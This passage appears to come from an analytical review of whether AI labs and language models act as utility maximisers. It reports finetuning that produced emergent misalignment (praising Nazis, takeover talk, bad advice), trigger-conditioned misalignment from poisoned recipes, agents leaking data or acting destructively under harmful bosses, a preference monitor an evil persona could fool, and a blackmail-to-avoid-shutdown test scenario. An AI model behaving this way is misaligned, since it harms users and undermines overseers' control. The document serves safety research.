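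Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is "conceptual rather than empirical" and that the same evidence would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose cases that ended in disaster, which can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. They also concede that AI companies pay much more attention to this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

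They propose testing the idea by tracking successive versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the policies should become more permissive after competitive events such as a rival's release. Researchers could then check the results against the accounts of former staff and extend the method to governments.

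This test could distinguish normalisation from learning, but not from calculation. A company that knows the risk exactly may also relax its policy when a rival gets ahead, because it now loses more by waiting. Internal records would be more useful because they could show managers' private estimates of the risk. In the principal–agent model, those estimates stay high while managers approve releases, whereas under normalisation they fall along with the standard.

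Researchers could also check whether a company judges each model by a fixed limit or by the last model it accepted. Suppose a company allows 5 dangerous responses per 1,000 test questions, but in practice accepts any model that is no more than 20% worse than the previous one. After ten releases it could be accepting 31 per 1,000, even though no single decision looked reckless.

Incentives and normalisation may work together. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list incentives and poor perception of risk among the lessons from past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn. They warn that people can come to carry out risk-management procedures for their own sake, whether or not these reduce risk.

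### Whether a company has one set of preferences

Staff at the leading AI companies disagree in public about how much risk is acceptable. Barkett and colleagues mention Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports wrote that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

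In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

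Disagreement of this kind can prevent a group from having consistent preferences even if each member's are consistent. As an invented example, suppose a company's staff consist of three equally large groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release the model | Use it internally only | Stop training |
| B | Use it internally only | Stop training | Release the model |
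| C | Stop training | Release the model | Use it internally only |

Group C might think that a powerful model is more dangerous when outsiders can't examine it. Two of the three groups prefer release to internal use, two prefer internal use to stopping, and two prefer stopping to release. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity and no utility function can represent them. If the staff voted on two options at a time, the result would depend on which pair they considered first.

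But because AI companies don't decide by staff vote, a chief executive with firm views can impose a consistent ranking, and the company may then behave much like a single agent even while many employees object. Staff may also want the same things and disagree only about how likely a disaster is, as NASA's engineers and managers apparently did. When critics resign, the remaining staff agree with each other more. The reports are therefore good evidence that AI companies contain conflicting views, but weak evidence about how consistently the companies choose.

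### When the inside view matters

To predict whether a company will keep a safety rule under pressure, a regulator needs to know who inside it can stop a release, who pays that person, and whether staff must prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, and separating the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it. At Thiokol, requiring such evidence would have restored the usual burden of proof, which was to show that a launch was safe.

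Such a reform can exist on paper without working. After Challenger, the Presidential Commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA set up an office at headquarters, but Vaughan reports that it lacked that authority and that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Anyone who modelled NASA as a single agent that had learned from the accident would have missed this.

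A finance ministry can ignore most of these details when forecasting how a tax on computing power would change total investment in AI. Suppose the tax raises the price of computing by 10%, and past price changes suggest that companies buy 0.5% less for every 1% increase. The ministry can then expect them to buy about 5% less, whoever wins the arguments inside each company. As Simon noted, many different decision rules lead buyers to cut back when prices rise. The forecast is less reliable if a handful of companies do most of the buying, because an unusual decision by one board could then noticeably change the total.

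## Whether language models act on the preferences they report

A language model's preferences ought to be easier to study than those of a company, whose staff disagree. The model is a single program, and a researcher can ask it the same question thousands of times. Several groups have asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. The functions fit the answers well, but it is much less clear whether they predict what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

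### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and also swapped the two outcomes because many models favour one letter. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs it expected to be most informative, mainly those whose outcomes seemed about equally good.

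To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. Whenever the agent compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew one number from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher number. For outcomes x and y:

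P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z. If x's mean is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the agent picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If it is 2 higher, the probability is 98%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices. The formula closely resembles Boltzmann rationality, and under both, an outcome's utility doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

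Any set of answers has some best-fitting numbers, even if a coin produced the answers. The numbers mean something only if they also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on 23 models, and looked separately at two of the axioms behind utility functions:

- Completeness: more capable models were more decisive, choosing the same outcome more consistently whichever letter it had.
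- Transitivity: among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples.
- Fit: the fitted utilities predicted left-out choices more accurately as models grew.

Decisiveness is a loose measure of completeness, because a model that was indifferent between all options would still satisfy the completeness axiom. The results on cycles and fit are stronger evidence. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

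Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and found some of these values disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

The researchers offered two pieces of evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of A and B answers. First, a simple formula could recover the utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. But information can be present inside a model without influencing what it does. Second, when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Open answers are closer to behaviour than A and B answers, but they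 are still stated preferences about a hypothetical situation.

### A promised reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and saving various numbers of animals, people of different religions and people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

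Then they gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. Each model wrote two pieces for every comparison, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking, such as saving 60 people, and one for an outcome from the bottom third, such as saving a single cockroach.

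Three other language models judged each pair of pieces in both orders, without seeing the promises in the prompts. They could declare a tie, and did so for more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Zhou and Ackerman excluded the ties and ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
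| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

If the promised outcome made no difference, the first prompt would win 50% of the time. The interval of 48.7% to 53.6% includes 50%, but is also consistent with a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman also examined each of the 28 combinations of model and task. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of them, while the instruction to try hard reliably improved it in 25.

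### Whether the test could have missed an effect

The same judges detected a large improvement from the plain instruction on the same four kinds of task. This rules out two explanations for the first result, that the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad and that the tasks left no room for improvement. Part of the improvement they detected was length, since the instruction made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. A model could also have written more for a preferred outcome, but the difference there was under two words.

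Utility maximisation could explain the 51.2% if writing better had no downside for a model. A maximiser would then do its best for any outcome it preferred to nothing happening, and would try as hard to save a cockroach as to save 60 people. But this also implies that a model offered a good outcome is already doing its best. In the test of the plain instruction, both prompts promised to fund treatment at a children's hospital, yet the models wrote much better when told to. Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome were also no better than pieces written for the hospital without the instruction, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

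A larger difference in utility didn't reliably make the preferred outcome win more often either. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs into tenths by the size of the difference. The preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time in the top tenth and 49.6% in the bottom tenth, but the figures in between went up and down, and the overall trend was close to zero. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. On automatically marked programming problems, models solved 57.7% when promised a preferred outcome, 59.5% when promised a dispreferred one and 57.3% when promised nothing.

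*Utility Engineering* leaves open whether models act on the preferences they report, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by the ranking. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and actions in games about money and the environment. The study fitted preferences to a model's answers, used them to predict the final round of each game, and compared the predictions with what the model did. It used the final round because a player there has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

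### Choosing a task and then doing it

A test that uses an imaginary sponsor is weak if the model doesn't believe the sponsor exists. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Revealed Preferences* by making the chosen task itself the outcome. They offered 20 models a choice between two tasks, and each model had to name one on the first line of its answer and then do it.

In one experiment, language models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and others were more creative, such as writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. Most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both kinds required answers of the same length, so a preference for shorter answers does not fully explain their choices. The difference was larger in more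 capable models.

In another experiment, the models chose between questions, most of them from Quora. They strongly favoured explaining concepts over recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. When told to write whatever they like, models mostly produce contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers wrote a category of questions to elicit this kind of text, and it was the favourite of almost every model.

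Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences don't come from deliberate training. For example, a company selling an assistant has no reason to train it to avoid tedious work. They are probably right about tedium, but they couldn't check where any of the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before developers trained them to be assistants.

As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences, both for questions and for a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The evidence that their preferences were also more consistent is more mixed. For questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But some weak models strongly favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, which can create cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For professional tasks it was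 −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because Wang and colleagues measured which task a model picks, while Zhou and Ackerman measured how well it does a task it has been given. An earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, looked at both. Models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. A fitted utility function may therefore predict a model's choices fairly well but its effort hardly at all. In people, choice and effort usually go together, which is probably why a consistent ranking looks so much like a motive.

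### The same options on a different menu

Even a model's choices can depend on things that a utility function should ignore. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

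A language model produces each word, or part of a word, by giving every candidate a score and then picking one at random, with probabilities that follow the Boltzmann formula and scores in place of expected utilities. A setting called the "temperature", equal to 1/β, controls how random the choice is. The inner workings of seven of the models are public, so Buchanan and Foster could read their scores directly, which nobody can do with a person. But the formula applies to every word a model writes, including "the", so it doesn't establish that the scores measure preferences. The scores can measure preferences only if they are consistent from one menu to another. Buchanan and Foster tested this consistency in six ways, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

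| Test | What it requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | No sudden jumps in preference as a portfolio gradually changes | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | No cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Completeness | Answering with one of the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treating two identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
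| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

The low scores for reflexivity may be harmless. When both portfolios were identical, GPT-4o picked the same letter more than 99% of the time, which costs an investor nothing. Mazeika and colleagues had interpreted this habit as indifference in a model that has to pick a letter, and treating such answers as ties improved their predictions. The habit matters when two options are different but nearly as good, because the model's choice can then depend on the order in which they are listed.

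Independence of irrelevant alternatives differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about gambles. The lowest score, 0.122, corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. If a model was evenly split between two portfolios, adding a third that was worse than both could make it choose one of the original two over the other 94% of the time. If the odds had been 1,000 to 1, they might fall to 65 to 1, and the choice would almost always stay the same. Models can therefore rank portfolios consistently and still fail the test, because the strength of their preferences can change while the order stays fairly stable.

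People fail this kind of test too, as Peterson and colleagues' data on gambles showed. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were, on average, more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure instead of practical use, an influence also known from consumer research. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. A modeller could count a treat as a different outcome with its own utility, but if every change of wording needs a new utility, the utility function no longer predicts anything.

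Within a fixed format, though, a simple utility function described the portfolio choices well. It was:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, but by different amounts. For example, a model might choose between a safe portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. With the β of 0.0031 estimated for Qwen3 8B, the safe portfolio has a value of about 4.6 and the risky one about 8.8, so Qwen would usually choose the risky one. With the β of 0.0114 estimated for Ministral 3 8B, the values are about 3.6 and 0.1, so Ministral would usually choose the safe one. Someone who delegates an investment without mentioning risk may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company's model they use. Buchanan and Foster also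 trained one model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices came close to both targets.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a highly capable AI were to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, its failures should have a pattern, because they would all serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a pattern there is in the mistakes models make now. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

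error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The split is easiest to follow with the Brier score, one of three error measures they used. Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes it 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a model answers ten times and picks A four times and B six times. Then:

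- The average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- The average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72.
- The variance is the rest, 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48, or 40% of the error.

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
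| A eight times, B twice | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

The models in the middle two rows are wrong equally often, but one repeatedly gives B as its wrong answer, while the other's wrong answers vary. The model in the last row is the most accurate of the four, yet it has the highest share from variance, because occasional mistakes count as variance even when they are all the same. The share can therefore rise as performance improves.

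Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the share of error from variance was higher when models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. When they compared attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were also much less consistent, although about equally accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to be only a result of harder problems taking longer. This comparison also avoids the problem described in the last row of the table.

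The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds. As models grew, their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably, so variance made up more of their remaining error.

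Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average over attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The main models Hägele and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all came out in the first half of 2025. Later models may be better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes during long tasks, and that would change the result. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose tasks with a clear right answer, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as a model improves if developers had trained it on a badly chosen objective.

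### Competing explanations

The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone. A person who received the same offer in an email would probably ignore it. The models did worse work when the outcomes were harmful, which is some evidence that they believed the offers. But developers train models to be reluctant to help with harmful requests, so a model could react to harmful words in a prompt without believing that anything will come of them. A better test would use promises that the researchers keep and the model can check, such as donations it can look up. If preferred outcomes still had no effect, disbelief would be a poor explanation.

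Alternatively, the models may have believed the offer but not cared about it. A dog show judge can rank a hundred dogs consistently without wanting to take any of them home. Models were trained on a lot of text in which people compare outcomes, and they may have learned to make consistent comparisons as a skill, just as they learned to translate. This fits the results better than disbelief does, because it explains why the rankings improve with capability, as other skills do. It also explains why a direct instruction works when an incentive doesn't, since developers train models to follow instructions and not to earn rewards from sponsors. It explains Wang and colleagues' results less easily, because nobody set out to teach models to avoid tedious work.

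The bias and variance results provide little evidence about whether models have goals that last beyond a single task. A model that gives five different wrong answers to a physics question may have been trying to answer correctly each time, so the variation in its answers shows that it is unreliable without ruling out a stable goal. A model could also make random mistakes on nearly all its tasks but behave consistently in the few situations where some unintended goal was at stake. Tests made up of exam questions and programming tasks would probably miss this.

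### When a utility function is a useful description

A fitted utility function is useful when a model's job resembles the test. If a charity asked a model to choose which of two projects to fund, the rankings in *Utility Engineering* would be directly relevant, because the choice itself would be the harmful act and would require no further motivation. Zhou and Ackerman are right that a troubling ranking is not necessarily a safety concern, but such rankings still matter where people use models to rank applicants, patients or grant proposals. Thousands of paired choices can also reveal a bias that the model would deny if asked.

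Describing a model with a utility function can help even when the fit is imperfect. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models fall short of maximising expected utility, but used utilities to separate two causes of bad decisions. A model that recommends the wrong medicine may misestimate the risks, or it may weigh them differently from the patient. Better information would correct only the first mistake. The method describes what a model does, not how it does it, so these are as-if utilities in Friedman and Savage's sense.

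A utility function fitted to a model's reported preferences is a poor guide to how hard the model will work, and nobody should assume that it describes what the model will pursue over weeks of independent work. Zhou and Ackerman found no link between ranking and effort in the seven models they studied, but these did not include the most capable ones available, so the link could still appear in others. A developer who finds an alarming preference should test whether it changes the model's actions in the setting where it would do harm, and repeat the test with different wordings, sets of options and personas, since a utility function fitted under one set of conditions may not apply under another.

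## Predicting a language model from the role it plays

A language model can answer as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a villain, and its choices may depend on which persona it is simulating. This suggests a behavioural way to predict those choices, by working out which role the model is playing and asking what someone in that role would do. March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness explains people's behaviour in much the same way. The most useful test case is a 2025 experiment in which models learned one bad habit and then changed in many other ways.

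### Trained on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The answers in the training data contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards the model sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked about taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

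How often it happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions registered in advance. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the eight questions were picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure.

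One control group was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because only the users' requests differed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way still wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned models did.

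The effect had not vanished completely, however. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the openly requested code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like requests for teaching materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Emergent misalignment is also inconsistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tried showed it in both of two training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found more of it after training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.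 When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

### What each kind of model would have predicted

A utility-based model's predictions depend on which outcomes the modeller includes. If the outcomes are kinds of code, the training raises the utility of flawed code and implies nothing about medical questions. If they are effects on the user, unrequested flaws suggest that the language model gives harm to users a positive utility. This version predicts bad medical advice and explains the second control, since a teacher who wants flawed code isn't harmed by getting it. But the training data fit both versions, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The second version also doesn't easily explain the praise for Nazis, because an agent that wanted to harm users would do better to keep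 their trust.

A model built from habits predicts that the language model will write insecure code and show no other change. This is roughly what happened in most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, but the prediction is wrong for GPT-4o.

A role-based model predicts the broad change, because someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways. But the fullest version of this explanation appeared only after the experiment, so it gets less credit than a forecast would.

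### The persona selection model

That version comes from three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. It has three steps:

1. A language model first learns to predict text, including novels and arguments on web forums. To predict what a person in the text will say next, it has to represent that person's beliefs and aims, so it learns to simulate many personas.
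2. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. This refines one persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.
3. Any further training example is evidence about the Assistant. It shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

Marks and colleagues are willing to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as a reader might to a character in a novel. They are more careful about attributing them to the network that simulates the Assistant.

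The third step resembles a Bayesian update, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the first hypothesis / chance under the second)

Suppose the Assistant is either a saboteur or careful, and the odds that it is a saboteur start at 1 to 10,000 (all numbers here are invented). When a user asks for ordinary code, a saboteur inserts a flaw 50% of the time, and a careful assistant makes one by accident 5% of the time. Each flawed answer to such a request in the training data therefore multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 50/5 = 10. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters supply it 90% of the time, so each example leaves the odds unchanged.

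| Flawed answers in training | Probability of a saboteur if nobody asked for the flaw | Probability if the user asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 99% | 0.01% |

The same rule therefore predicts both the main result and the control result, which counts in its favour. But it gets the timing wrong. In the invented example, six flawed answers make it almost certain that the Assistant is a saboteur. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples, by which point it had learned at least 93% of the coding task. More realistic numbers would slow the update, but they wouldn't obviously explain why the model learns the narrow skill first. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to treat training as only updating on evidence.

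Another difficulty arises if the Assistant could also be a third character, a bad coder who is careful about everything else but writes flawed code as often as the saboteur does. No amount of flawed code can then show which of the two the Assistant is. If the bad coder starts out four times as likely as the saboteur, the saboteur's probability will settle at about 20%. Nobody has measured these starting odds, so a modeller could choose them after seeing the results to fit 20%, 6% or 0%.

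### Looking for the villain inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that training on bad data brought out a character the model had already learned.

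Nadaf found a related pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow bad behaviour either, so the block may have prevented learning in general. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it was spread over four subjects. The persona model can explain this, because a person who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who is wrong about one. The control result fits the persona model less well, because training this Qwen model on openly requested insecure code produced at least as many misaligned answers as training it on the original data.

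Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that playing a villain is the wrong explanation for emergent misalignment. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told unaltered models to act evil, using a larger set of questions, distance made no consistent difference. The correlation averaged −0.08 over four models, although in one of them it was about as strong as after harmful training. Rewriting the same training content in another format, for example by turning bad medical advice into coding exercises, roughly halved the misalignment.

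Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can learn a narrower role than that of a general villain. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

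A defender of the persona model can reasonably reply that characters, like people, behave differently in different settings, and Dubiński and colleagues themselves write of "conditional personas". But few people would have predicted a character who is malicious only near the sea. If the modeller adds a new condition after every surprising result, the persona model becomes as flexible as a utility function with a new term for every choice.

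### Preferences that belong to a persona

If a model's preferences belong to its persona, a utility function fitted to one persona may be wrong for another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had each model choose between two tasks at a time and fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. Then they looked for a signal in the model's internal activity that tracked these utilities. On new tasks, the signal they found had a correlation with the fitted utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

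Next, they compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topics. The signal was on average 4.5 points lower for the harmful tasks when Gemma was acting as its usual Assistant, but 1.2 points higher when a prompt told it to play an evil character. A similar signal from a separate model that only encodes the content of text did not reverse, so the reversal in Gemma wasn't just a response to the words in the conversation.

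The signal also influenced Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues strengthened it on the description of one task and weakened it on the other. Reversing this cut the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 99% to 1%. The same intervention worked on six other personas, including the evil one.

The personas therefore seem to share some machinery for ranking tasks, even though they rank them differently. The sharing is only partial, since the signal found in the Assistant had a correlation of just 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. That was still better than the correlation of −0.15 for the Assistant's own utilities.

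The two kinds of model can be combined for prediction. The role determines which utility function applies, and the utility function describes the choices within that role. A developer who monitors the signal also needs to know the role. A high reading on a harmful task would be alarming in the Assistant, but a safety monitor that treats high readings as good would flag as safe the tasks an evil persona prefers.

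### Bosses, colleagues and memories

Organisational researchers would also ask about the model's surroundings. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into simulated jobs with a boss, colleagues and a long-term memory, each of which could be protective, neutral or harmful. A harmful boss pressed for immediate results, harmful colleagues treated shortcuts as normal, and harmful memories contained grudges or examples of acting first and checking later. The researchers tested six models on 210 tasks in 16 combinations of these conditions. Other language models judged whether the agent had leaked information, done something destructive or delivered poor work, and the researchers checked these verdicts against human judgements.

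In neutral surroundings, 26.7% of runs were unsafe. Changing the surroundings had large effects:

| Change | Unsafe runs, in percentage points | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Protective boss replaced by a harmful one | +42.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Protective colleagues replaced by harmful ones | +39.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Protective memories replaced by harmful ones | +33.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Protective colleagues added to a harmful boss | −5.8 | 3 of 6 |
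| Protective boss and colleagues added to harmful memories | +14.5 | 6 of 6 |

Agents leaked information in 16.5% of runs with no harmful influence, 60.1% with two such influences and 50.3% with all three, so the effects didn't simply add up. The effect of a harmful boss also varied by model. It raised the share of unsafe runs from 30.0% to 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but only from 12.9% to 21.4% for Tencent's HY-3.

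Luo and colleagues compare the first three rows of the table with research on people, who also misbehave more under abusive managers and among badly behaved colleagues. In the human studies, employees often retaliate against an abusive manager. In Workerville, the harmful boss could ask the agent to skip checks, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. This weakens the comparison, because an agent that merely obeyed would behave the same way as one that resented its boss. A better test would use a boss who insulted the agent but asked for nothing unsafe.

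The last row is harder to explain by analogy with people. A supportive boss and careful colleagues made every model less safe, although they ought to help a human worker with a grudge. Luo and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour in people and agents can have different causes.

An organisation can also rely on checks instead of good influences. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that writes documents using several agents with separate roles. One drafts the text, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The third agent cannot open the sources, whereas a human reviewer could break a rule against looking at them.

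Over 474 small projects, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of the projects, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. On one impossible task, it first tried to invent content, then refused and suggested alternatives without being instructed to.

These results show that one agent can object to another's work even when both run on models from the same family, Claude 4.5. Waites observed a single working system and did not vary its structure, so the results don't show that separating the roles made the documents more reliable. A fair comparison would give one agent all the sources and the same number of revisions, and have people check both sets of documents.

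### How far character training carries over

If training examples are evidence about a character, developers should be able to improve a model's behaviour broadly by teaching it good character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried this on older Claude models. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

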